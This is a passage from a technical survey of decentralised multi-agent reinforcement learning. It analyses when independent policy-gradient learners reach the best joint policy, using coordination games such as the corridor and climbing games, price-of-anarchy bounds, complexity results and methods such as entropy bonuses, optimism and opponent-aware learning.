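- the log-probability gradients have length at most 1, and the Fisher information matrix stays above μ_f times the identity;
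- for every policy, a linear combination of the log-probability gradients approximates the advantage of each joint action, with a mean squared error of at most ε_bias under the best policy.

The expected distance from the best joint policy after T updates is then a sum of these error terms:

| Source of the error | Size, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| Number of updates T | 1/T |
| Advantage outside the span of the gradients | √ε_bias |
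| Limits of the critic network | ε_critic |
| Batch of M samples for N agents | √(N/M) |
| Incomplete averaging over t rounds | proportional to (1 − η^(N−1))^t |
| Finite critic training and network size | shrinks with more critic steps; width m and depth D enter as m^(−1/24) and D^(−4) |

Some of these terms shrink very slowly. Halving the width term requires a network about 17 million (2²⁴) times as wide. For ten agents in a ring with weights of 1/3, the averaging bound takes about 13,600 rounds to halve, although the true error halves in about five.

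The global claim depends on ε_bias. By the performance difference lemma, the shortfall J* − J equals the current policy's advantage, averaged over what the best policy does and divided by 1 − γ. Replacing the advantage by its approximation costs at most √ε_bias, and what remains is proportional to the gradient of J. Together,

J* − J ≤ √ε_bias / (1 − γ) + ‖∇J‖ / μ_f.

A small gradient therefore implies a nearly optimal joint policy, provided ε_bias is small.

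Under a product policy, ε_bias can't be small in the corridor game. The log-probability of a joint action is a sum of one term per agent, so any linear combination f of its gradients is a function of the first robot's action plus a function of the second's. It follows that f(a,a) + f(b,b) − f(a,b) − f(b,a) = 0, while the same combination of rewards is 2 + 1 − 0 − 0 = 3. This difference of 3 is spread over four joint actions, so f differs from the reward by at least 0.75 for at least one of them. At p = q = 1/2, the best fit is 1.25 for (a,a), 0.25 for (b,b) and 0.75 for a mismatch, which is off by exactly 0.75 for every joint action.

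What counts for ε_bias is the error at (a,a), where the best policy always is. It equals 3(1 − p)(1 − q). The shortfall per step splits exactly into this error and the part that the gradients capture:

| p = q | Part the gradients capture | Error at (a,a) | Shortfall per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.1 | −1.26 | 2.43 | 1.17 |
| close to 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |

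The assumption must hold for every policy, so √ε_bias is at least 3 per step. No joint policy falls short of the best by more than 2, so the bound is uninformative here. A larger actor network would not remove the error, because it still produces a sum of per-agent terms, although Zhang, Oh and colleagues write that the term stays small because neural networks approximate well. A central controller would bring the error to 0, because it has a separate probability for (a,a).

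In their model, an agent's reward depends only on the state and its own action, so the corridor game needs a small change to fit. The state records the last pair of corridors, and the reward comes one step later. This multiplies the advantages by γ and doesn't affect the argument. The condition on the Fisher matrix fails too. In a game with one state and two actions, the gradients of one agent's log-probabilities all lie on one line, so the matrix is singular whenever the agent has more than one parameter.

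The experiments can't answer this question. In one, several language models learn jointly, each from its own reward model, and their average reward rises, but it would also rise if they were approaching a poor local maximum.

*Distributed Neural Policy Gradient Algorithm for Global Convergence* (Dai, Mo and colleagues, 2025) also assumes that every agent observes the global state and all actions, and that rewards are private. The communication links may change over time, as long as the network is connected over every period of some fixed length. Each critic adds up the outputs of one neural network block per agent, and each block takes the state and that agent's action as input. The critic therefore makes the same error of 0.75 in the reward on the corridor game.

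That error does not change the gradient. At p = q = 1/2, the fitted sum rates a above b by 0.5 for each robot, which equals the correct slope, 3q − 1. In general, the part of the reward that a least-squares fit misses averages to zero over the partner's action, so it drops out of every agent's gradient. Dai and colleagues show that their networks have this compatible structure. Learners with such a critic can follow the true gradient to a stationary point, but they may still not reach the best joint policy.

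Besides a well-behaved network and bounded rewards, the proof assumes a smooth objective, gradient estimates with limited variance, and a bounded ratio between discounted and long-run visits to each state and action. The feature vectors must also be spread out, so that the probability of one lying within u of any given plane through the origin shrinks in proportion to u. No game with finitely many states and actions meets this condition if its features have two or more dimensions. In such a game, some feature vector occurs with a fixed positive probability, and a plane through the origin can be chosen to contain it, so the probability doesn't shrink to zero with u.

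Two more assumptions concern the class of functions that the critic approaches as its width grows. This class must contain the Q-function of every policy during training, and a function built from the ratio of how often the best policy chooses each joint action to how often the current policy does. Both assumptions fail in the corridor game because the class contains only sums of per-agent terms. The ratio is 1/(pq) at (a,a) and 0 elsewhere, so any such sum differs from it by at least 1/(4pq) in some cell. This bound is 1 when p = q = 1/2 and 25 when p = q = 0.1.

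If all assumptions hold, the average shortfall over K updates has four parts. The first falls like 1/√K, the second like the inverse square root of the batch size, and the third like T_c^(−3/8), where T_c is the number of critic steps per update. The fourth shrinks as the networks get wider. The assumptions require the game's rewards to be a sum, so none of the four parts measures how far the rewards are from one.

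The simulation is consistent with this interpretation. Six robots start at the same node of a small road network and are penalized for every step until they arrive, with a larger penalty when several use the same road. The learners came close to the value of a central algorithm that Dai and colleagues describe as provably optimal, and their gradient approached zero. In that game, a robot that waits for a clear road lowers its own collision penalty, whereas a robot that leaves corridor b by itself only loses reward.

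## How far below the best joint policy can the result be?

The loss from ending in the worse corridor depends on how often learning ends there and how much lower its reward is. To vary both, let the reward be K for (a,a), 1 for (b,b) and −c for a mismatch, with K at least 1 and c at least 0. The original two-corridor game has K = 2 and c = 0.

### How often the robots end in the worse corridor

The expected reward is now

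J(p, q) = 1 − (1 + c)(p + q) + S·pq, with S = K + 1 + 2c.

The first robot's slope is Sq − (1 + c), which is zero at q = m, where

m = (1 + c) / (K + 1 + 2c).

By symmetry, the saddle is at p = q = m. As in the original game, a line through the saddle separates the two basins if the robots store their probabilities directly and use a step size below 1/S. The robots end in corridor a if p + q starts above 2m, and in corridor b if it starts below.

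This line cuts a triangle with two sides of length 2m off the square of possible policies. The triangle's area is 2m², so a uniformly random start leads to b with probability 2m².

| K | c | Saddle value m | Chance of ending in b | Average final reward | Share of the best reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.333 | 22% | 1.78 | 89% |
| 10 | 0 | 0.091 | 1.7% | 9.85 | 99% |
| 10 | 50 | 0.459 | 42% | 6.20 | 62% |
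| 100 | 1,000 | 0.476 | 45% | 55.1 | 55% |

A larger prize in corridor a shrinks the triangle, and a penalty for mismatches enlarges it. But m never exceeds 1/2, so the chance of ending in b is at most 1/2, and the average final reward is always more than half of K. Robots that start at p = q = 1/2 reach a whenever K is above 1.

Sakos, Leonardos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Beating Price of Anarchy and Gradient Descent without Regret in Potential Games* that the same limit of one half holds for gradient learners in a class of symmetric two-action potential games, and that it is tight. In their experiments with larger games, where agents earn a reward only if their actions match, the average result was typically about 83% of the best.

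The update rule also changes the chance of ending in b. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014) studies the small-step limit of multiplicative updates for games with c = 0. Along every learning path, the ratio of p(1 − p)ᴷ to q(1 − q)ᴷ stays constant, so the boundary between the basins is a curve instead of a straight line. For K = 2, this raises the chance of ending in b from 22% to 26%. At the least favourable K, the average final reward is between 83% and 87% of the best.

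Gradient learners do better here because corridor a is also *risk-dominant*, meaning it is the better choice against a partner who picks each corridor with probability 1/2. Sakos and colleagues prove that gradient learners reach the best equilibrium more often than multiplicative learners exactly when that equilibrium is risk-dominant.

Independent gradient learners can do badly even in a potential game. Suppose a robot in corridor b earns 1 whatever its partner does, while a robot in corridor a earns 10 if its partner comes too and loses 50 if it doesn't. A robot then does better in a only if its partner chooses a with probability above m = 51/60 = 0.85. Gradient learners both end up in a from only 2(1 − m)² = 4.5% of starting policies, and on average they earn 14% of the best reward.

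### The penalty game

As an earlier example showed, once robots have three actions, sharing a reward no longer ensures that they reach the best joint policy when they start by choosing at random. In the penalty game of Claus and Boutilier, two agents each choose left, middle or right. They earn 10 if both choose left or both choose right, 2 if both choose middle, and a penalty k ≤ 0 if one chooses left and the other right. If exactly one agent chooses middle, they earn 0. All three matching choices are strict equilibria.

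Against a partner who chooses at random, left and right each earn (10 + k)/3 on average and middle earns 2/3, so middle is the best choice for any k below −8. At k = −100, left and right average −30. Claus and Boutilier tested learners that estimate the value of actions and gradually reduce their random exploration. They concluded that with a penalty this large, such learners are almost certain to reach the worse equilibrium.

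The best and worst equilibria can be arbitrarily far apart. If the reward of 10 is replaced by K and k is set to −K, left and right each average 0 against a partner who chooses uniformly at random. Exact gradient learners that start with equal probabilities then always end up choosing middle, with a reward of 2. This is 20% of the best reward for K = 10 and 0.2% for K = 1,000. Mixed equilibria can be even worse. In the original game with k = −9.9, both agents choosing left or right with probability 1/2 each is an equilibrium with a reward of 0.05.

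The outcome from exactly equal starting probabilities is sensitive to small changes, however. With K = 10 and k = −100, the large penalty makes each agent's slope very sensitive to the other's preference. If both agents start with a preference for left over right of one percentage point, and they use exact gradients and small steps, this shared preference grows fast enough to take both to the reward of 10. Agents that estimate their slopes from samples have to detect this difference while mostly observing the penalty.

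Claus and Boutilier's climbing game has a best reward of 11, but some mismatched actions incur a penalty of 30. Their learners first settled on a joint action worth 5, where one agent could gain by switching. They then moved to one worth 6 and finally to an equilibrium worth 7, where they stayed.

The same failure, *relative overgeneralisation*, occurs in games with several states. In an example from *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), two agents move between locations. The best outcome is for both to go to location 2, but they incur a penalty of 10 if one goes to a neighbouring location instead. Ordinary learners concentrate on location 4, which has a lower reward but is safer.

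### The price of anarchy

The *price of anarchy* is defined here as the total return of all agents at the worst equilibrium divided by the highest total return of any product policy. Some authors use the inverse. In the generalised corridor game with c = 0, this ratio is at most 1/K, since (b,b) is an equilibrium.

Positive bounds need some restriction on how agents affect one another. Chen, Zhang and Doan (2022), in *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient*, extend such a restriction from one-shot games to Markov games. Let V(π) be the sum of all agents' returns. A game is *(α, β)-smooth* if, for every pair of product policies π and π*,

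Σᵢ Vᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ) ≥ αV(π*) − βV(π).

Each term on the left is the return of one agent that switches alone to its part of π*. At a Nash equilibrium π, no such switch pays, so the left side is at most V(π). Rearranging gives

V(π) ≥ α/(1 + β) · V(π*).

If every agent earns at least a fraction 1 − ε of what its best reply would earn, the guarantee becomes (1 − ε)α/(1 + (1 − ε)β). In the corridor game with c = 0, let π be "both choose b" and π* be "both choose a". A robot that switches alone from b to a earns 0, so α can be at most β/K, and the guarantee is always below 1/K.

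*Covering games* have a much better guarantee. Agents choose which tasks to cover, and the team's reward is the total value of the covered tasks. *Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics* (2023) proves bounds for Markov versions in which no agent's actions affect another agent's state. If all agents receive the team's reward, every equilibrium earns at least half of the best possible total.

The result can be exactly half of the best. Suppose robot 1 can do task X or task Y, and robot 2 can do task X or stay idle. Each task is worth 1, even if both robots do it. If robot 1 does X and robot 2 stays idle, the team earns 1 instead of the possible 2, but neither robot can improve this alone.

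A different division of the reward raises the guarantee to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. An agent that covers a task alone receives its full value, two agents on the same task each receive about 42% of it, and three each receive 25%. In the example, robot 2 now earns 0.42 by joining robot 1 on X. Robot 1 then earns more by moving to Y, so the poor equilibrium disappears.

For softmax learners, Chen, Zhang and Doan prove convergence to a Nash equilibrium in Markov potential games, so the smoothness bound applies to the learners' final policy. The theorem assumes exact gradients, agents that see the full state and visit every state, and a step size of at most about 0.00005 for two agents with γ = 0.9. It also assumes that all scores converge, but softmax scores grow without limit as the policy approaches a deterministic one. Read literally, this assumption therefore fails in the corridor game from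 almost every starting point.

Chen, Zhang and Doan also bound the return during learning, for a rule in which every agent computes an approximate best reply by natural policy gradient in each round, and only the agent with the largest gain keeps its change. If the game is smooth and the potential is positive and never exceeds the total return, all but a limited number of the joint policies earn nearly α/(1 + β) of the best total return or more. The agents have to compare their gains to follow this rule. Chen, Zhang and Doan have no such bound for agents that all update at once.

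Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, argue that the price of anarchy is a poor guide to what learners do. Adding a constant to every reward leaves all gradients unchanged but can change the price of anarchy to almost any value. In the original corridor game, adding 98 to every reward raises the price of anarchy from 33% (the mixed equilibrium earns 2/3 of a possible 2) to nearly 99%. Subtracting 0.6 lowers it to about 5%. The robots learn the same policies in all three cases.

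The worst equilibrium may also be one that learners almost never reach, like the all-b policy in the earlier product game. Piliouras and colleagues prove that the pure equilibria behind the worst-case bounds for congestion games are strict saddles.

A good price of anarchy doesn't guarantee a good result for learners that never converge. For congestion games with very many agents and delays that grow like the p-th power of traffic, Piliouras and colleagues show that learners with too large a step size can cycle, and that their average cost is then 2ᵖ times the optimum, much worse than at equilibrium.

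### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

A common-reward game with a full reward table is easy to solve centrally, because the highest entry in the table gives the best joint action, which is therefore also a Nash equilibrium. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) notes that this is tractable while the number of players is small.

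However, a hundred robots choosing between two corridors have about 10³⁰ joint actions, so large games need a shorter description. In a *network coordination game*, agents are the nodes of a graph, each link has a small common-reward table for the two agents it joins, and each agent's reward is the sum of the rewards from its links. A hundred robots have at most 4,950 links, so their tables have fewer than 20,000 entries in total.

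Finding the best joint action can then be NP-hard. For example, if each linked pair earns 1 for choosing different corridors, it is the maximum-cut problem. Every equilibrium of this game still earns at least half of the best total, because a robot that chose at random would earn half of its possible reward on average, and a best reply earns at least that much.

Finding any equilibrium is a different kind of problem, since one always exists. Two complexity classes describe such searches:

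- *PLS* contains problems in which every candidate has a score and a list of neighbours, and the task is to find a candidate that no neighbour beats. A solution exists because scores can't rise forever, but the climb may take exponentially many steps.
- *PPAD* contains problems that amount to following a path through an exponentially large graph from a known end to another end. The path must stop somewhere, but it may be exponentially long.

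*CLS*, for continuous local search, is the class of search problems with both properties. A continuous rule moves a point, a continuous potential tracks its progress, and the task is to find a point where the rule barely improves the potential. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2020) proves that CLS is exactly the overlap of PLS and PPAD, and that finding a point where gradient descent stops on a bounded region is *CLS-complete*, meaning that the problem is in CLS and every other problem in CLS can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for it would solve all of them, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

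Gradient learners in a potential game perform this kind of search, but their objective contains products such as pq and no squares, because each agent's expected reward is linear in its own probabilities. Earlier hardness proofs for functions of degree two needed squares, so they don't cover this case. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan covered it in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (September 2026). They proved that finding an exact Nash equilibrium of a network coordination game is CLS-complete, even with two actions per agent. The same holds for network congestion games in which each road's delay is proportional to its number of users.

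The proof starts from a hard problem containing squared variables and replaces each variable x with two agents' probabilities, whose product stands in for x². Making the two probabilities equal is difficult, so the proof adds control agents. If some of these agents randomise at an equilibrium, the paired probabilities are equal and give a solution. If they all choose fixed actions, those actions encode a solution to a discrete version of the problem.

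### What hardness means for approximate equilibria

These results don't contradict the earlier convergence rates. For n agents with two actions and link rewards between 0 and 1, the ascent argument shows that projected gradient steps reach an ε-Nash equilibrium of a network coordination game within

T = 2n³/ε²

updates. This is polynomial in n and 1/ε. For 100 agents and ε = 0.01 the bound is 2 × 10¹⁰, and each further decimal digit of accuracy multiplies it by 100.

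The hardness results instead concern the case where log(1/ε), roughly the number of digits of accuracy, may grow in step with the size of the game, as explained in *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2023). An efficient algorithm would then have to reach 20 digits with only moderately more work than 10, whereas the gradient bound grows by a factor of 10²⁰. This case includes exact equilibria, because a sufficiently accurate approximation can be rounded to an exact one in polynomial time. The results do not rule out an efficient algorithm for a fixed accuracy such as 0.01.

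Gradient learners that get close enough to a strict equilibrium reach it exactly. The hardness results imply that, unless every problem in CLS can be solved in polynomial time, there are network games in which learners need more than polynomially many updates to reach an exact equilibrium.

Requiring all agents to use the same policy can make an equilibrium hard to find, even with two players. Ghosh and Hollender (2024) prove in *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs* that finding a *symmetric equilibrium*, in which both players use the same mixed policy, is CLS-complete for two players with a common reward. The restriction applies to learners that share one set of parameters, and to identical learners in a symmetric game that start with the same policy and follow exact gradients, because their policies stay the same.

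Symmetric policies can also be very poor. Suppose ten robots earn a reward of 1 only if they all choose different corridors out of ten. The best symmetric policy is to choose each corridor with probability 1/10, which succeeds with probability 10!/10¹⁰, or about 0.04%. Robots with separate policies could each take a different corridor and earn the reward every time.

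## Can decentralised learners reach the best joint policy?

Two robots that follow the gradient of their shared reward stay in corridor b once both rarely choose a. To leave it reliably, learners need a different objective, a different kind of search, or information about their partners. The methods below mostly succeed in the corridor game, but some of them find a game with three actions harder.

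### A bonus for randomness

The *entropy* of a policy measures how random it is. It is zero for a fixed action and largest when all actions are equally likely. *Entropy regularisation* adds the entropy of every agent's policy to the objective, multiplied by a weight ι. In the corridor game the objective becomes

1 − p − q + 3pq + ι[h(p) + h(q)], with h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The term 3pq creates the poor local maximum, because it makes the objective curve upward when both robots shift towards a together. The entropy curves downward everywhere, with a second derivative of −4 at p = 1/2 and more negative values elsewhere. When ι exceeds 0.75, 4ι exceeds 3 and the downward curvature outweighs the upward curvature at every joint policy. The objective is then concave with a single stationary point, so gradient steps lead there from any start.

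Zhang and colleagues prove a general version for their networked actor-critic. The entropy in each local state has a fixed weight, however often the agent visits that state, so each agent can compute its entropy gradient exactly from its own policy. If ι times the smallest state weight exceeds a bound on the curvature of the average reward, the regularised objective at the last policy approaches its optimum. With fixed step sizes, the gap shrinks geometrically to a floor that depends on sampling noise, the critic's features and the limited neighbourhood. The theorem assumes that every agent keeps the probability of each action above some δ throughout learning. The convergence rate is proportional to δ², so convergence can be very slow when δ is small.

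The price is that the learners maximise the wrong objective. The bonus keeps them partly random, and random robots miss each other:

| Weight ι | p = q at the optimum | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.91 | 1.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 1.92 |
| 0.33 | 0.998 | 1.99 |

The theorem's proof uses a coarser bound on the entropy's curvature and needs a weight of at least 1.5 here. At that weight the robots earn slightly less than if both had stayed in b. Concavity also isn't necessary, because the objective has only one stationary point for any weight above about 0.32, although it is concave only from 0.75. Below 0.32 the poor local maximum returns.

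Agents that don't see the full state can fare worse. In the hidden-marker example, the objective becomes concave once ι exceeds 8/9. Swapping left and right leaves the objective unchanged, so its only maximum is then at p = 1/2, the policy with the lowest reward. The learners reach the global optimum of the regularised objective, as the theorem guarantees, but earn 2/3 instead of 1.

Zhang and colleagues call the bonus a remedy but not a universal fix, because it has to be strong. In their experiment with the network of machines, they vary the critic and don't test the bonus.

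### Lowering the weight, and the climbing game

One improvement is to start with a large weight ι and reduce it slowly. This works in the corridor game. As ι falls from 1 to 0, the optimum moves continuously from p = q = 0.80 to (1,1), and learners that follow it end with a reward of 2. They could even skip the gradual reduction and switch at ι = 1 to their most probable action, which is already a.

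The theorem covers only a fixed weight, however, and the climbing game of Claus and Boutilier shows that no general guarantee for the reduction is possible. Two agents with three actions each share these rewards:

| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1: c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

For two agents and one state, the concavity threshold is a quarter of the largest interaction between two pairs of actions. In the corridor game the interaction is 2 + 1 − 0 − 0 = 3. Here it is 11 + 7 + 30 + 30 = 78, so the weight must be at least 19.5. With a bonus this large, both agents choose almost at random, and the unique optimum has an average reward of about −1.6, which is less than any matching pair of fixed actions would earn.

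The path from there leads to the wrong equilibrium. Against a nearly random partner, action a averages about −6 for either agent, and c is the only action with a positive average. Both agents therefore shift towards c as the weight falls. Once agent 2 mostly plays c, agent 1 prefers b, which earns 6 instead of 5. Agent 2 then prefers b as well, for a reward of 7. The optimum on this path earns about 4.9 at ι = 5 and 6.7 at ι = 1, and it approaches 7 as ι goes to zero. By ι = 5 the agents choose a with probabilities of 1.5% and 0.4%. In the penalty game with a large penalty, the path leads to the middle action in the same way. Reducing the weight more slowly doesn't help, because the path still starts from nearly random policies.

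### Searching over whole policies

To reach 11, a method has to let an agent respond to a partner who has committed to a. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021) give such a method in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*. They also give, to their knowledge, the first proof that independent learners reach the best joint policy in games with random state changes. The agents see the full state but exchange no messages and needn't know that other agents exist. The proof covers teams and *common interest games*, in which every agent strictly prefers the same set of joint policies to all others.

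Learning proceeds in long phases, which begin and end at the same time for everyone:

1. As in the two-loop algorithm described earlier, all agents keep their policies fixed for the whole phase. Each policy is deterministic, apart from a small probability of a random action.
2. Each agent runs Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of every action in every state from experience.
3. At the end of the phase, the agent works out which of its policies are nearly best replies. It also computes a score for the policy it has just used.
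4. It compares this score with its best score in the last W phases, its *aspiration level*.
5. If the score is close enough, the agent keeps its policy or moves to a best reply, but with a tiny probability γ it picks a policy at random. If the score falls short, it picks a random policy with a much larger probability κ.
6. It discards its value estimates and starts the next phase.

When an agent would otherwise move to a best reply, it stays put with some probability, called *inertia*. This prevents two mismatched robots from swapping corridors forever.

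Suppose both robots are in corridor b and have never tried a together. Eventually one of them draws a policy at random and picks a. For one phase they are in different corridors, and each would do better by switching to the other's. If each stays put half the time, the pair is equally likely to end up together in a or together in b. With γ = 0.01, a first visit to (a,a) takes about 200 phases.

Random deviations break up (a,a) as easily as (b,b), so any advantage for a has to come from memory. Robots that recently met in a and now meet in b score below their aspiration, so they experiment with probability κ. With κ = 0.1, they return to a after about 20 phases, while a stay in a lasts about 200. Lowering γ to 0.001 makes stays in a about a hundred times as long as stays in b. The window W has to be long enough for the robots to remember the better score while they search.

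The same process solves the climbing game. From (b,b), one agent eventually tries a for a whole phase, and its partner's best reply is then a. The agents incur the −30 penalty for a phase or two, but it doesn't enter an average that guides later learning. Gradient learners never get this information about best replies, because they change their policies by small amounts and always evaluate actions against their partner's current mixture.

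By the theorem, for any ε, the probability that the agents are playing a best joint policy is eventually at least 1 − ε, if γ is small enough compared with κ and the window and phases are long enough. The agents still leave the best policy occasionally because they never stop experimenting. A second version replaces the window with a preset aspiration level. If that level separates the best policies from all others, and experimentation by satisfied agents fades out, the agents almost surely settle on a best policy permanently. Setting the level requires knowing in advance roughly how good the best policy is.

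Yongacoglu and colleagues tested both versions on a game with two agents, two states and two actions. Coordinating correctly in the bad state costs 13 instead of 10 in the short run but usually leads to the good state. The game has one best policy and three inferior equilibria. The table gives the share of phases in which the agents used the best policy.

| Version | Steps per phase | γ = 0.05 | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.001 |
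|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window of 30 phases, best replies | 10,000 | 64% | 90% | 97% |
| Window of 50 phases, random search only | 5,000 | 43% | 78% | 95% |
| Preset level, best replies | 7,500 | 65% | 91% | 98% |
| Preset level, random search only | 7,500 | 24% | 56% | 91% |

The preset level was a total cost of 30 over the two starting states. The best policy has a total cost of 26.8, and the best inferior equilibrium has a total cost of 55, well above that level.

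Time is the main price. Each phase of up to 10,000 steps evaluates a single joint policy. For an idealised version in which the agents know when they are at the optimum, the proof guarantees that the share of time there is at least

P / (P + Σγᵢ), where P is the product of κᵢ/Mᵢ over all agents

and Mᵢ is the number of agent i's deterministic policies. In the test game Mᵢ is 4, and the formula guarantees only 24% for the top right entry of 97%, because it ignores the help from best replies. For agents with five actions and ten states, Mᵢ is almost ten million. Two such agents with κ = 0.1 would need a γ of about 10⁻¹⁷ for a guarantee of 90%. An exponential worst case is unsurprising, since finding the best joint action in a large team can be NP-hard even with all rewards known.

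The agents also need a common clock. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2023) removes this requirement for a related algorithm by keeping the learning rate constant, so that data from a partner's old policy quickly loses its influence on the estimates. Their theorem guarantees an equilibrium with high probability. They write that the team-optimal algorithm can be adapted in the same way, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

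### Discounting bad luck

Another family of methods keeps ordinary step-by-step learning and treats low rewards as the partner's mistakes. In distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller proposed in 2000, an agent raises its estimate for an action after a good outcome and never lowers it. In the climbing game, agent 1's estimates for a, b and c become 11, 7 and 5, and agent 2's become 11, 7 and 6, so both choose a. Yongacoglu and colleagues note that this method provably reaches the best joint policy in teams without randomness in costs or state changes.

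The method can fail badly when outcomes are random. If (b,b) gave a reward of 14 half the time and 0 otherwise, its average would still be 7, but the agents would record 14 for b and prefer b to a.

Hysteretic Q-learning (2007) softens the rule by also lowering estimates, but at a smaller rate than it raises them. In the climbing game, each agent rates a highest against a partner who chooses at random if the lowering rate is less than one seventh of the raising rate. Lenient learners (2006) ignore many low rewards early in training and fewer later. Both methods had experimental support but no proof that they reach the best joint policy.

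*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (September 2025) gives this idea a defined objective. It evaluates a policy as if the team could deviate from it towards better actions, at a price that grows with the size of the deviation. For the standard measure of distance between distributions, the value of a one-step game becomes

(1/β) ln E[e^(βr)],

where r is the reward and β > 0 sets the degree of optimism. As β approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary expected reward. A large β gives most of the weight to the best outcomes. Each agent needs only its own samples, because it can average the exponentials over its partners' actions without seeing them.

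In the corridor game, learning with this objective is equivalent to raising the prize in corridor a from 2 to e^β + 1. The chance of ending in b from a random start falls from 22% to 9% for β = 1 and to 2.3% for β = 2. It never reaches zero, because (0,0) remains a local maximum for every β. This is consistent with the paper's theorem that, for deterministic policies, the stationary points of the optimistic objective are exactly the Nash equilibria. Optimism therefore shrinks the basins of poor equilibria without removing them. In the climbing game, both agents prefer a against a random partner when β is above about 0.13.

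The sample-based update has a milder form of distributed Q-learning's weakness. An agent can't tell whether a high reward came from chance or from its partner's good choice, and the derivation requires deterministic state changes. If (b,b) gives a reward of 14 or 0 at random, an optimistic agent with β = 0.3 values it at 11.7, more than the certain reward of 11 from (a,a).

The experiments support the method mainly in the small game. On a ring of four positions, ordinary learners settled on the safer meeting place, as described earlier, whereas optimistic learners with exact values spent most of their time at the best one. The second test was a table that two agents tilt to keep a ball centred, with ten random seeds per method:

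| Method | Final return (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Optimistic, β = 0.04 | 169.2 ± 1.6 |
| Optimistic, β = 0.01 | 168.6 ± 2.0 |
| Optimistic, β = 0.003 | 168.1 ± 2.5 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 167.9 ± 2.0 |
| Ordinary independent Q-learning | 167.1 ± 4.1 |

The best optimistic learner beats ordinary Q-learning by 2.1, or about one and a half standard errors. Ordinary learners already do well on this task, so it is a weak test of whether learners can escape poor equilibria. The clearest difference is that the ordinary learners' results vary more from run to run.

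### Anticipating how partners will learn

An agent can also take into account that its own policy changes what its partners learn next. Suppose robot 1 expects robot 2 to take one gradient step of size η, from q to q + η(3p − 1). If robot 1 differentiates its future reward with respect to p, it gets an additional term for the effect of p on that step:

3η(3p − 1).

This *peer-learning* term is negative whenever p is below 1/3. A robot that mostly uses b loses reward if its partner moves to a, so it benefits from keeping its partner in b. If both robots use the correction, the boundary between the basins stays at p + q = 2/3 and 22% of random starts still end in b.

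The result is different in the game from the last section in which corridor b always gives a reward of 1, while a gives 10 with a partner and −50 alone. In that game, a partner's move to a never lowers a robot's expected reward, and raises it whenever the robot has some chance of choosing a. The peer-learning term is 3,600ηp, which is positive for every p above zero, so it pushes both robots towards a.

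Games of this second kind, called stag hunts, are the main test in Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*. They use Meta-MAPG, an existing method that corrects an agent's policy gradient by differentiating through several future updates of the agent and its partners. They prove that the correction enlarges the region from which convergence to a chosen equilibrium is certain, provided that the correction also pulls towards that equilibrium when the agents are near it. Because a permanent correction would shift the point where learning stops, they fade it out after a warm-up. Ordinary policy gradient then converges to the equilibrium if the warm-up has brought the agents close enough.

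On a grid of 441 starting policies in the stag hunt, the share that led to cooperation rose from 27.0% with ordinary policy gradient to 42.6% with Meta-MAPG. The method gained 72 starting points and lost none. Further runs used 100 random seeds and separated the parts of the correction:

| Method | Stag hunt | Iterated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| Correction for own future learning only | 27% | 8% |
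| Correction for partners' learning only | 42% | 32% |
| Both corrections | 42% | 37% |

In the stag hunt, the whole effect comes from the peer-learning term. Giving ordinary policy gradient a larger step size, chosen to match the size of Meta-MAPG's early updates, left cooperation at 27.2%. Strengthening Meta-MAPG's correction raised cooperation to 62.8%, so more than a third of the starting policies still led to the worse equilibrium. Fading the correction out made no measurable difference. With the fade, 42.5% of runs cooperated, compared with 41.25% without it.

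Shcherbinin and colleagues then trained neural policies with 25 seeds per method. Their baseline was independent PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move a policy, with a separate actor and critic for each agent. In a layout of the cooking game Overcooked where two cooks must work together, independent PPO reached a mean return of 3.10, compared with 4.77 for the peer-learning correction alone and 2.71 for both corrections together. The median was zero for every method. A single run with a return of 117 contributed 4.68 of the 4.77, and independent PPO found some cooperation in more runs than the peer-learning correction did. Fading the correction out at a fixed time failed in all 25 runs. In the other tasks the methods mostly reached similar scores, and in the prisoner's dilemma all of them ended in defection.

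The evidence for peer-aware learning comes from games with two actions and known basins. To compute the correction, agents also need their partners' policies and a model of how those partners learn, so they are no longer independent learners in the sense used here.

### When the policy class prevents exploration

Neural policies for continuous actions can fail before the choice between equilibria matters. They often use a Gaussian, which has a single peak. Zhang, Balim and Li (2026), in *Decentralized Diffusion Policy Learning for Enhanced Exploration in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, study independent softmax learners that replace their policy with the nearest Gaussian after each update.

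In one example, each agent chooses a real number x and loses 10x², which draws it towards zero. Narrow bonuses at −0.5 and 0.5 slightly outweigh this loss, and actions near −0.5 also give the agent a small chance of success. The team reaches a highly rewarded goal state only if all agents succeed at once. A policy with several peaks can keep sampling actions near both bonuses, but a Gaussian centred on zero stays there and narrows with every update, so the agent soon stops sampling actions near −0.5.

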